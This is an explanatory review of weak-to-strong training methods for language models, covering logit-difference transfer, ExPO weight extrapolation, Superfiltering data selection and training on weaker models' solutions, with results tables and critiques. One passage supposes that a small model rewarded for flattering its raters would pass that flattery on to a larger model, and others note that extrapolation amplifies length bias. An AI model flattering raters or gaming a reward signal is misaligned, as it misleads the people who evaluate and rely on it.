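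Wu and colleagues tested whether training helps simply by making the student more confident. For Qwen3-4B, they replaced the damaged copy with the original model's own probabilities, spread out more evenly. Training with this substitute left the AIME 2024 score at 73.1%, compared with 73.4% before training, while training with a pruned copy raised it to 75.8%. This suggests that the type of damage matters, but the difference is small for a test of 30 problems, and the researchers had also used AIME 2024 to develop the method.

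### When the difference misleads

Subtracting one small model's logits from another's removes the errors they share, but leaves random differences between the models and unwanted behaviors that tuning introduced.

Random differences are a particular problem when the small models read text unlike anything they would write. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on either the first 2,000 or the first 6,000 tokens of its answers. After 40 steps, training on 6,000 tokens had moved the model further in the small pair's direction, but its average AIME score was 45.6%, compared with 48.8% for 2,000 tokens. They suggest that the small pair's scores became unreliable late in the answers. They also found that a higher total score from the small pair did not reliably go with higher accuracy, and that the best penalty for moving away from the starting point varied between pairs.

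The damaged copies of Qwen3.5-4B show a similar limit. On the HMMT problems, rounding the copy's weights to 8 bits gave the student 56.0%, slightly below its starting score, because the two models hardly differed. Rounding to 3 bits gave 68.3%, but at 2 bits the score fell to 49.9%. The two models must differ enough for the student to learn from the contrast, but the negative model must still be competent enough for the differences to be informative. In the W2S-OPD study, the student improved more when a 4B model was paired with a 0.6B model than with a 1.7B one, so a wider gap helped within that range.

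Some useful changes don't transfer well even when the small model has learned them. Zhu and colleagues used the logit difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2 1.5B to train the 7B base model. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 7.7% to 9.3%, which closed only about 5% of the gap to Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They attribute the small gain to the importance of good data in instruction tuning, and the small pair apparently could not replace that data.

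The maths gains may also depend on abilities the student already had. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 73.4% on AIME 2024 with thinking mode on. That is higher than the 68.9% the larger Qwen3-8B reached with thinking mode off after W2S-OPD. The test settings differed, but the comparison suggests that the small pair may largely have brought back a way of reasoning the 8B model could already use. A student can also raise its average over 32 attempts by more reliably solving the kinds of problem it could already solve, without solving any new ones.

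None of these studies tested what happens when the small model is rewarded for mistakes during tuning. The reinforcement learning runs used problems with checkable answers, so the rewards were reliable. In a toy experiment, Zhu and colleagues rewarded a small model only for writing summaries of a certain length, and the large model learned that preference about as well as if it had been trained directly. A small model that had learned to flatter its raters would presumably pass on the flattery just as well, and a high α or a low γ would exaggerate it.

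## ExPO and the extrapolation of weights between two checkpoints

The same kind of exaggeration is possible directly in a model's weights. ExPO, short for model extrapolation, takes two checkpoints of one model, from before and after preference training, and moves the weights further in the direction that training took them. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, compute

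new weights = aligned + α × (aligned − initial)

The initial checkpoint has been trained to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The aligned checkpoint is the same model after preference training with DPO or RLHF. If a weight is 0.20 in the initial checkpoint and 0.26 in the aligned one, and α is 0.5, the new weight is 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.29. ExPO does this to every weight with the same α. The result is a single model that runs as fast as either checkpoint.

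"Weak" here means less aligned, since both checkpoints are the same size. The method also creates the stronger model by computing its weights, rather than guiding an existing one. The version published in 2025 has a new title, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, which describes the method better.

The two checkpoints must descend from the same model as well as share an architecture. In two models trained separately from scratch, weights in the same position may have quite different functions, so subtracting one model's weights from the other's wouldn't isolate the effect of preference training. This requirement limited the experiments because many well-known developers, including those of Llama and Gemma, had released their final chat models without the SFT checkpoints. Zheng and colleagues therefore had to use less prominent models.

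### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation combines two models by setting each weight to a value between theirs. For example, a weight of 0.20 in one model and 0.26 in the other becomes 0.23 at the halfway point. This is a common way to combine models. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies it for models that answer directly and models that reason at length. When Zheng and colleagues interpolated between an SFT model and its preference-trained version, the resulting model's reward usually fell between those of the two originals.

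That result suggested running the idea backwards. Suppose the aligned model is already a mixture of the initial model and a better one that nobody has trained:

aligned = (1 − γ) × initial + γ × better

Solving for the better model gives the ExPO formula, with α = 1/γ − 1. Setting α to 0.5 therefore means guessing that training went two-thirds of the way to that model. Dong and colleagues list ExPO as a parameter interpolation method, which is understandable given this derivation, but ExPO extrapolates, since the new weight of 0.29 lies outside the range between the two checkpoints' values, 0.20 and 0.26.

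### Why a further step might help

Write Ω(θ) for how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences, θ₁ for the aligned weights and Δθ for the change that training made. For a small enough step,

Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α · ∇Ω(θ₁) · Δθ

The gradient ∇Ω(θ₁) points in the direction in which Ω rises fastest. Its dot product with Δθ is the slope along the line from the initial model through the aligned one. If the slope is still positive at the aligned model, a small further step along that line improves the model.

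Extrapolation helps only if training stopped before the best point on the line through the two checkpoints. Zheng and colleagues think it usually does, partly because preference training penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, and partly because the reward signal reaches the weights only through sampled text, which makes it noisy.

The approximation ignores curvature. Suppose Ω equals 4t − t² along the line, where t is 0 at the initial model and 1 at the aligned one. At the aligned model, Ω is 3 and its slope is 2. For α = 1 the formula predicts 5, but the true value is 4, which is the peak. For α = 2 it predicts 7, but the true value is 3, the same as at the aligned model. Any larger α gives a lower value than the aligned model has.

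The extra step also amplifies any flaws that preference training introduced, such as unnecessarily long answers. The controlled experiments used the preference dataset UltraFeedback, in which the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can learn to write longer answers as well as better ones.

### Stopping training early and extrapolating

Zheng and colleagues trained several copies of a 7B SFT model with DPO on different shares of UltraFeedback, then applied ExPO to each. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the SFT model started at 4.7% with the correction for length and 8.7% without it.

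| Share of preference data | α | Win rate, before → after ExPO | Length-controlled win rate, before → after ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 5.9 → 17.9 | 10.4 → 16.3 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8.6 → 22.7 | 12.9 → 21.3 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 12.1 → 17.7 | 14.6 → 16.6 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 14.7 → 18.0 | 17.3 → 20.2 |

A model trained on a fifth of the data and then extrapolated with ExPO beat the fully trained model, even when ExPO was applied to that model too. An α of 8 means that extrapolation moved the weights a further eight times the distance that training had. This fits the description of extrapolation as a small step only because training on so little data had barely moved the weights.

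Longer answers account for a good part of the improvement. Correcting for length cut the gain from 12.0 to 5.8 points in the 10% run and from 14.2 to 8.4 points in the 20% run. On the development prompts, ExPO raised the 20% model's reward from 4.37 to 6.08, but the average length of its answers grew from 294 to 567 tokens.

To test this directly, the researchers sorted the training pairs by how much longer the preferred answer was than the other, with the largest differences first. The partly trained models received higher rewards than before, but ExPO did worse with them. The best α fell from 8.0 to 0.2 in the 10% run and from 2.5 to 0.4 in the 20% run, and no value of α helped in the 40% run.

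ExPO enlarges the change that training made, but a higher learning rate or more passes through the data do not have the same effect. Doubling the number of passes in the 20% run raised the reward from 4.37 to 4.93, but ExPO could then raise it only to 5.06, compared with 6.08 from the shorter run. After three passes, ExPO gave no improvement. Of the optimisers tested, AdaGrad produced the worst model before extrapolation (3.42) and the best one after it (6.25, with α at 15), so a checkpoint's quality is a poor guide to how far it is worth extrapolating from.

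### Results from 1.8B to 70B

The researchers also applied ExPO to twelve finished models that other developers had released. Besides AlpacaEval 2.0 they used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10. These are eight of the twelve:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 1.8B | 4.0 → 4.3 | 5.17 → 5.26 |
| InternLM2 7B | 18.3 → 22.7 | 7.72 → 7.80 |
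| InternLM2 20B | 24.9 → 27.2 | 8.13 → 8.26 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.2 → 11.7 | 6.35 → 6.38 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 15.5 → 17.6 | 7.00 → 7.26 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 21.2 → 25.7 | 7.79 → 8.03 |
| Starling 7B beta | 25.8 → 26.4 | 8.10 → 8.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | 36.0 → 37.8 | 8.08 → 8.45 |

All twelve models improved on both benchmarks, but only modestly. The average gain is about 4.4 points on the plain win rate and 2.1 after correction for length, so the correction again removes roughly half of it. On MT-Bench the average gain is about 0.12. The largest MT-Bench gain reported in the 2024 version was 0.66, for InternLM2 7B, but the 2025 version gives that model a higher starting score (7.72 instead of 7.14), which reduces its gain to 0.08.

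The gain grew with model size in the Tulu family, but in InternLM2 the mid-sized model gained the most, so it isn't clear that larger models benefit more.

ExPO works with several kinds of preference training. The researchers tried it on models trained with seven other algorithms from two SFT checkpoints, and it raised the reward in 13 of 14 cases, by between 0.02 and 0.71.

### Choosing α

No formula gives the right α in advance, so Zheng and colleagues try several values. Each resulting model answers a set of development prompts, and they keep the value whose answers get the highest average score from a separate reward model. For the twelve released models, they tried only 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Seven of the twelve ended up at 0.5, the top of that range, so a wider search might have found better values.

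The search for α in the partly trained models started with widely spaced values and then narrowed the range. In the 20% run, α = 2 was much better than no extrapolation and α = 4 was worse than none, and three more tries led to 2.5. Each try took about five minutes on one A100, so the whole search took about half a GPU hour. Training on 20% of the data took 2.5 GPU hours, compared with 12 for all of it, so the search used up little of the time saved. Because the search involves no further training, one 24 GB graphics card is enough for a 7B model.

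The search gives ExPO about 1,000 development examples that the ordinary models didn't use. To check whether this was unfair, the researchers trained the ordinary models further on those examples, but the models still fell well short of ExPO. The reward model may also prefer long answers, which is harder to rule out. It wasn't used to train any of the models, but it could share a bias with the judges that were.

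### Pairs of checkpoints that fail

ExPO usually fails when the initial checkpoint is a base model and the later one is its SFT version. The extrapolated model often had trouble ending its answers or produced formatting tokens in the wrong places. Zheng and colleagues suspect that SFT changes the weights too much for the first-order argument to hold, because it typically uses a higher learning rate and more steps, and has to teach the model a new dialogue format.

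Heavy preference training can cause the same problem. Storm-7B had gone through three rounds of iterative DPO, and even an α of 0.1 made it collapse, probably because it had already overfitted to its reward model. A developer who has only the finished model can't easily predict this without trying the extrapolation.

ExPO may also weaken other abilities. In the partly trained models, DPO improved truthfulness but lowered scores on the GSM8K maths problems, and ExPO amplified both effects. The 2024 version emphasised that ExPO slightly raised the released models' average scores on six knowledge and reasoning tests. The 2025 version is more cautious and concludes that ExPO amplifies the side effects of preference training in most cases, though usually less in models that have already finished training.

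### Using an earlier checkpoint during training

ExPO uses the earlier checkpoint once, after training has ended. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it during training, to help a model that already gives the correct token nearly all the probability. Such a model has little left to learn from the usual loss, because training pushes down each wrong token in proportion to its probability, and those probabilities are now tiny.

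They first fine-tune a base model in the usual way, which gives a strong checkpoint and a weak one (the base model). They then continue training on the same kind of data, but compute the loss from a mixture of both models' logits:

mixed logits = λ · strong logits + (1 − λ) · weak logits

with λ at 0.5. Suppose A is the correct token, the strong model's logits for A, B and C are 6, 2 and 0, and the weak model's are 3, 2 and 0. The strong model alone gives B a probability of 1.8%. The mixture has logits of 4.5, 2 and 0, and gives B 7.5%. Only half of the resulting push reaches the strong model, because its logits have a weight of one half in the mixture, but that is still about twice the push it would have received on its own.

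After training, the strong model runs alone. With λ at 0.5, the mixture formula can be rearranged as

strong logits = mixed logits + (mixed logits − weak logits)

This has the same form as ExPO with α = 1, but with logits instead of weights. Training fits the mixture to the correct answers, so removing the weak half leaves a model that lies beyond the mixture, in the direction away from the weak checkpoint. The description and the printed algorithm differ on whether the weak model also keeps learning, but the rearrangement holds either way.

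The method also chooses its training examples by comparing the two checkpoints' entropy. With the default settings, it mostly returns to examples on which the model has become much more certain, because such quick learning may be brittle.

| Model | Maths, ordinary SFT → with weak checkpoint | Code, ordinary SFT → with weak checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.5 → 56.2 | 47.1 → 48.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.1 → 69.1 | 63.1 → 66.8 |
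| Qwen3-8B-Base | 66.7 → 72.9 | 71.2 → 77.6 |

These are averages over seven maths and two coding tests. Example selection, without mixing logits, accounts for part of the gain. On three of the maths tests, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 54.1 to 56.3, and the full method reached 59.9. Chen and colleagues also tested adding random noise during training, which scored 65.0 on maths with the 4B model, against 69.1 for their method. The main comparison doesn't include a version that only flattens the strong model's own probabilities, so we can't tell from it how much the weak checkpoint's particular mistakes contribute.

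The training data contains reference answers throughout, so the earlier checkpoint strengthens a training signal that is already good. The experiments don't test supervision by a weak model whose labels may be wrong.

### Moving a weight change to a model of another size

A weight change from one model can be useful in another model of the same shape. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) took the difference between the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.0 and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1. Without further training, the resulting model often performed about as well as the official instruct version of Llama 3.1.

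Transferring parameters between models of different sizes is much harder. *Neural Incompatibility* (2025) describes the gap as "unbridgeable" in its subtitle, and showed in simple experiments that transfer fails unless the two sets of parameters are aligned first. Earlier methods needed training to make the transfer work. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) describes one, Seeking, which extracts the most important parameters from one model, uses them to initialise a small add-on to the other, and then fine-tunes. Another, LaTen, does a little training beforehand to align the parameters.

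A method called Theseus manages without training. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, start from the observation that a weight change in one layer matters only through what it does to that layer's activations. They run the same inputs through both models and record what goes into and comes out of each layer. They then find one map that best lines up the two models' inputs and another for their outputs, allowing rotation but no stretching. The change for the second model is

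new change = output map × old change × input map

Because the maps don't stretch anything, the change keeps its overall size when it moves into a wider model.

Theseus was tested by moving fine-tuning from a narrower image classifier to a wider one on eight datasets. The wider model averaged 58.8% untuned and 90.4% after its own fine-tuning. Adding the narrower model's weight change, padded with zeros to fit, gave 58.5%, and adding a random change gave 59.0%. Theseus reached 66.6% with two batches of inputs for the alignment, closing about a quarter of the gap. It gained 20 points on photographs of house numbers but less than half a point on car models.

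The evidence from language models is still inconclusive. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) compares two versions of the ADAPT method, one that uses distillation and one that adds a weight difference. At its best, adding the weight difference did as well as distillation, but it worked for only some models and set-ups. The weight differences it examined were similar in size but pointed in different directions, and the paper leaves open what determines whether a transfer will succeed.

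## Superfiltering and the choice of training data by a small model

When a small model chooses training data for a large one, their weights don't have to be matched, because only a list of examples passes from the small model to the large one. In *Superfiltering*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2 to choose the data for tuning Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. GPT-2 was released in 2019, and the version they used has 124 million parameters.

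The data consisted of instructions paired with answers. Alpaca, a widely used collection, has 52,000 such pairs, with answers from an older OpenAI model. Alpaca-GPT4 has the same instructions with answers from GPT-4. Tuning on only the few thousand most useful pairs would save most of the tuning time. But the usual ways of finding them run every pair through a large model, which can take longer than the tuning that follows.

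### The difficulty score

The method is based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For an answer y of N tokens to an instruction x,

PPL(y|x) = exp(−(1/N) · sum of log p(y_j | x and the earlier tokens of y))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/12, the perplexity is 12, as if it were guessing among 12 equally likely tokens each time.

An answer can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the instruction, such as an unusual name. The instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score therefore divides by the perplexity of the same answer when the model reads it without the instruction:

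IFD = PPL(y|x) / PPL(y)

Suppose an answer has a perplexity of 12 on its own. If adding the instruction lowers this to 6, the score is 6/12 = 0.5. The instruction helps a lot, so the model can presumably already follow instructions of this kind. If the instruction lowers the perplexity only to 10.8, the score is 10.8/12 = 0.9. The instruction helps little, so by the method's reasoning the model has more to learn from the example.

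Superfiltering keeps the examples with the highest scores below 1, so it would choose the second example before the first. A score above 1 means the instruction made the answer harder to predict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who introduced the score in *From Quantity to Quality*, take this as a sign that the instruction and the answer don't match, and they drop such examples.

Oddly, the rule puts an example that scores 0.99 at the top of the list and discards one that scores 1.01. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which uses the score to select examples of Verilog code for circuit design, defends 1 as a natural boundary that needs no tuning. That is a fair reason to put the boundary at 1, but it doesn't explain why the examples just below 1 should be the best ones.

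The 2023 version divided average losses, which are the logarithms of the perplexities. The boundary is still 1, but the ranking of examples can change. An instruction that lowers perplexity from 12 to 6 gives a perplexity ratio of 0.50 and a loss ratio of 0.72. One that lowers it from 3 to 2 gives ratios of 0.67 and 0.63, so the second example is harder by the perplexity ratio and the first is harder by the loss ratio.

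In that earlier work, Li and colleagues also computed the score with the model they planned to tune, after briefly training it on 1,000 varied examples. They called the result "model-specific", whereas Superfiltering depends on the score being much less specific to any one model.

### How closely the rankings agree

Li and colleagues scored the examples in three datasets with several models and compared each model's ranking with that of Llama 2 7B. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The GPT-Neo model in the table has 1.3 billion parameters.

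| Dataset | Correlation, GPT-2 | Correlation, GPT-Neo | Shared picks, GPT-2, top 5% | Shared picks, GPT-2, top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 0.80 | 28% | 49% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 24% | 51% |
| WizardLM 70k | 0.80 | 0.89 | 42% | 61% |

Two random selections of 5% would share about 5% of their picks, so GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B agree more than they would by chance. But they agree less than you would expect from the correlations. At the 5% setting, Llama 2 7B would not have chosen most of the examples GPT-2 chose. The correlations cover the whole dataset, including many easy distinctions in the middle and at the bottom, but the training set comes entirely from the top of the ranking.

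Li and colleagues suggest that the rankings agree because small and large models have learned from similar text. With both GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, the Alpaca tasks that scored highest were writing stories, lists and essays, and those that scored lowest were rewriting, editing and classifying sentences. They take this to mean that tasks score high when they need creativity and deep understanding.

A simpler explanation for much of the agreement between models could be that instructions differ in how much of the answer they contain. An instruction to edit a sentence already contains most of the answer, so any model that can copy will predict the answer far better with the instruction than without it. An instruction to write a story contains very little of the story. Two models could agree on which instructions help more without either understanding the task well.

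### Tuning on a small share of the data

GPT-4 compared each model tuned on selected data with the same model tuned on the full dataset, using 218 test instructions and showing the answers in both orders. The winning score is

1 + (wins − losses) / number of instructions

so anything above 1 favours the selected data.

| Dataset and tuned model | 5% of data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Llama 2 7B | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
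| Alpaca, Llama 2 13B | 1.174 | 1.069 | 1.142 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Llama 2 7B | 1.014 | 1.064 | 1.078 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Llama 2 13B | 1.041 | 1.046 | 1.078 |

In all twelve runs, the model trained on selected data beat the one trained on the full dataset, though sometimes barely. A score of 1.133 means 29 more wins than losses, and 1.014 means three. Human judges also favored the 7B models trained on selected data when comparing answers to 100 instructions. The model trained on 5% of Alpaca won 50 comparisons and lost 32, but the one trained on 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 won 49 and lost 46. The average over four standard benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 2.8 points, although the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell in five of the six 7B runs.

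A random 5% of Alpaca scored 0.936 with the 7B model, so discarding 95% of the data at random did surprisingly little damage. Much of the apparent efficiency comes from Alpaca itself, which is evidently repetitive. GPT-2's selection raised the score from 0.936 to 1.133. Dividing by the answer's own perplexity was essential, because selecting by plain perplexity gave a score of 0.261.

GPT-2 took 8 minutes to filter Alpaca, and Llama 2 7B took 161. Rating the examples with ChatGPT took 120 minutes, and using a separate reward model took 1,400. Models trained on the data selected by ChatGPT or the reward model were worse than those trained on GPT-2's selection. Llama 2 7B's selection produced a better model than GPT-2's, with a winning score of 1.303 at the 5% setting. When GPT-4 compared the two directly, GPT-2's selection lost at all three sizes, scoring 0.853, 0.761 and 0.927.

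For a single dataset of this size, a developer saves about two and a half hours but gets a somewhat worse model, which may not be a good trade. It looks better for someone who has millions of examples to filter, or only a small graphics card, since GPT-2 runs in about 6 GB of memory.

### What the small model contributes

In Superfiltering, GPT-2 only selected among existing answers, without writing or correcting any. The answers in Alpaca-GPT4 came from GPT-4, a far better model than GPT-2 or the Llama models trained on them.

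The score also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so a wrong answer can score like a difficult one. Take the question "What is 17 × 24?" with the correct answer, 408, or a wrong one, 418. GPT-2 is poor at arithmetic and would probably assign both about the same probability, and so give them similar scores. A model that can do the multiplication would assign 418 a much lower probability, but that would raise its score, and the method keeps examples with high scores below 1.

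Superfiltering therefore helps much more with using data efficiently than with shaping a model's values. Selection can still affect behaviour, for example by favouring long or flattering answers, but the score wasn't designed to control this. The results can't be expressed as PGR because the comparison is with the full dataset and GPT-2 never attempts the task. Anthropic's agents used the strong model's embeddings to filter weak labels, which was at least an attempt to find the wrong ones.

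### Retests on newer models and larger pools

GPT-2's scores remain useful for more recent models. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, used them to select 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. These are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 42.2 | 52.5 |
| Random 5% | 43.0 | 49.7 |
| Longest 5% of answers | 46.8 | 56.9 |
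| 5% chosen with GPT-2 | 46.9 | 56.8 |

The third row is a problem for Superfiltering, because choosing the longest answers needs no model. The two methods may partly favour the same answers. In a long answer, the earlier tokens help to predict the later ones and the instruction matters less, which would push the answer's score towards 1. On Magpie, a larger and cleaner dataset, selection by GPT-2 did slightly better than selection by length on the six standard benchmarks, scoring 69.0 against 68.3.

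Fu and colleagues also found that trivial changes in wording can affect the score. Replacing "average" with "mean" in one instruction lowered it sharply. In their own method, they ignore tokens that the instruction hardly affects and favor examples whose scores remain stable with noise added to the token vectors. This method, still using GPT-2, raised the averages to 47.7 and 57.5, but filtering took about 40 minutes instead of 12.

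Results from 2026 mostly favour Superfiltering on ordinary instruction data. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) found it a strong baseline, while random subsets often did worse than the full dataset. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared Superfiltering with IFD scores from the model being tuned. Superfiltering was slightly ahead in two sets of results (49.4 to 48.9 and 50.4 to 50.2) and slightly behind in a third (44.0 to 44.3). The small model did relatively worse in the original comparison, where Llama 2 7B's own scores were clearly better.

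The benefit doesn't extend to every skill. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models tuned on the full data scored higher on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Several selection methods, including IFD, did not improve performance on this test.

A more serious problem is that IFD selection can do worse than random sampling when the pool of data is large and mixed. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 326,000 examples from 5.8 million to tune Llama 2 7B. IFD selection averaged 35.7 over seven tests, compared with 44.5 for a plain random sample and 47.5 for one balanced across sources. It did very well on open-ended chat, with 57.4 on AlpacaEval, but scored only 17.0 on a reading test where the random sample scored 81.5. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to IFD's tendency to select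 data from particular sources.

They computed these scores with a 7B model after brief training, as in the 2023 method, so GPT-2 did not cause the failure. But the failure limits what ranking agreement can achieve, because if the large model's scores lead to a poor selection, a small model that reproduces them perfectly will make the same selection.

### Stronger models and harder data

Li and colleagues measured ranking agreement only up to Llama 2 7B. Increasing GPT-2 from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters raised the correlation on Alpaca only from 0.68 to 0.69, while GPT-Neo, slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2, reached 0.80. So similarity between the models may matter as much as their size.

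Other selection methods have given similar results. *SPICE* (2026) reports that models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters selected good data for models with more than 70 billion in the same family. When Llama 2 7B chose data for Qwen2 7B, the results were poor. *ProDS* (2025) found only a slight advantage from matching architectures, and *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) got better results for Qwen3-4B from a purpose-built 1.5B model than from the standard 1.7B one. All three methods use gradients, which show how an example would change a model's weights, so they may be more sensitive to architecture than IFD is.

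Ivison and colleagues had more success across model families with a method that compares hidden states to select examples resembling samples from the tasks of interest. Across eight tuned models, the average score was 61.9 when a 1.5B Qwen model selected the data and 62.5 when Llama 3.1 70B did. When Llama 3.1 70B was the model being tuned, the small selector gave a slightly higher score (82.7 versus 82.1). The method starts from sample questions with answers, so the choice of data doesn't depend on the small model alone.

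*Follow the Features* (2026) selects data using features extracted from a model's hidden states. Replacing a 12B model with a 270M one lowered performance by 6.7%, but the small model's selection still beat a random one by 40.1%. AlpacaEval scores elsewhere in the paper were only around 2%, so a large relative gain may be small in absolute terms.

Whether the same training sets work well at both model sizes matters more than agreement about individual examples. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this by tuning a 1.5B and a 7B Qwen2.5 model on the same selected subsets. The two rankings of the subsets had a correlation of 0.82, which the paper treats as an approximate signal. In pretraining, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found a nearly linear relationship between the losses of 80-million-parameter and 760-million-parameter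 models trained on the same kinds of data.

Some choices about data transfer less well from small models to larger ones. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times a model should repeat a limited dataset. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions worked better than 24 for a 35-million-parameter model, but worse for one with 80 million.

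Harder data is probably a bigger problem for IFD than larger models are. A capable model can easily predict 408 from the question "What is 17 × 24?", so it gives the example a very low score and the filter drops it. GPT-2 can't work out the product, so its score stays high and the filter may keep the example. The two models can agree about stories and edited sentences, where the score depends largely on how much of the answer the instruction gives away, and still disagree when the answer has to be worked out. Advanced maths and science consist largely of such cases, and stronger models will be able to work out more of them, so GPT-2's ranking should become less useful as the models it selects data for improve.

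## Training on solutions, corrections and critiques written by a weaker model

A weaker model can write the text that guides the stronger one, rather than choosing among existing answers as GPT-2 did. It can write solutions for the stronger model to imitate, rewrite the stronger model's answers, or critique them for the stronger model to revise. The two models exchange only text, so their vocabularies don't have to match.

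### Worked solutions

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained large models to imitate maths solutions from smaller ones. The small teacher writes one step-by-step solution to each problem, and the large student then trains on the text of these solutions with the usual loss:

L = −(sum of log p(y_t | x and the earlier tokens of y) over all tokens t)

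Here x is the problem, y is the teacher's solution and p is the student's probability. The student trains on the full reasoning as well as the answer.

The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the smallest specialised in maths. The teachers had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and another project had already trained them on MATH problems with reinforcement learning. The students had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so this is another way to transfer its effects from a small model to a large one, using written solutions instead of logit differences.

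Yuan and colleagues use the PGR formula, but their ceiling is the student's score after its own reinforcement learning. On the MATH test, the 7B student scored 60.2% before training and 80.2% after reinforcement learning. Imitating the two smallest teachers gave these scores:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student, trained on all solutions | Student, trained on correct solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
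| 0.5B | 32.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 |
| 1.5B | 59.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning. That figure comes from one test of a student trained only on the 1.5B teacher's correct solutions, which the researchers could identify because they had the answers. Training on all of the teacher's solutions recovered 58% of the gain.

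Training on the 0.5B teacher's unfiltered solutions lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. The formula still gives a recovery of 41% because the student remained far ahead of its teacher. Measured from the student's starting score, the gap closed is −41%.

When trained on correct solutions, the larger students recovered 66% to 94% of the possible gain, averaged over five tests, except in one pair that reached 175%. The 14B teacher in that pair scored only about three points below the ceiling for its 32B student, so a small improvement produced a very large percentage.

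### When the solutions are wrong

The researchers also trained students only on solutions with incorrect final answers. These are average scores over the five tests:

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student untrained | All solutions | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 14B | 7B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
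| 32B | 14B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Incorrect solutions produced most of the improvement in all three pairs. However, the 7B and 14B teachers were already much better at these tests than their students, and the 14B student only matched its teacher when it trained on incorrect solutions. The 7B student with the 1.5B teacher is the more interesting case, because the two started level and the student finished far ahead. Small differences in the table mean little, since one of the tests has only 40 problems and the researchers took a single answer to each.

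A wrong solution can be useful because its method may still be right. In one example, the problem came down to finding the last digit of 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰. The weak teacher set up this sum correctly but took the last digit of 5¹⁰ to be 0 instead of 5, so it answered 0 when the correct answer was 5. Before training, the student used the wrong method and answered 9. After training, it used the teacher's method and got the arithmetic right.

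Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested incorrect solutions on a larger scale, although their teacher, Qwen3-4B, was not generally weaker than its students. They collected 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions to the same 3,000 problems and trained separate students on each set. Training on the incorrect solutions produced 94.7% of the gain on maths tests that training on the correct ones did. A 4B student trained on the incorrect solutions also improved on the training problems, from 13.1% to 34.6%, so it can't simply have memorised the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn how to organise knowledge they already have into a long, step-by-step solution. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that solutions from a stronger model can be better training data than human-written ones, even when the model's final answers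 are wrong.

How a teacher solved problems also mattered more than its size. The 7B student reached 71.2% on MATH with the 1.5B teacher, but only 67.2% with a 32B teacher that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. A teacher can still be too weak, as the 0.5B teacher's unfiltered solutions show.

Training the 7B student on the 1.5B teacher's correct solutions took about one twenty-fifth of the time of reinforcement learning. Anyone without a trained teacher would also have to run reinforcement learning on the teacher. A small model can also write many more solutions than a large one with the same amount of computation. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024), the small model's solutions were more varied and together solved more of the problems, and models fine-tuned on them consistently did better than models fine-tuned on the large model's solutions.

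### Corrections after the answer

A small model that corrects an answer can copy most of it and change only what needs changing. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained models with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to do this. Each training example consists of a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c, and training reduces

L = −E[log μ(y_c | x, y_o)]

where μ is the small model's probability. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input. The researchers first taught the small model to copy answers unchanged, which improved the final results, and then trained it on the corrections.

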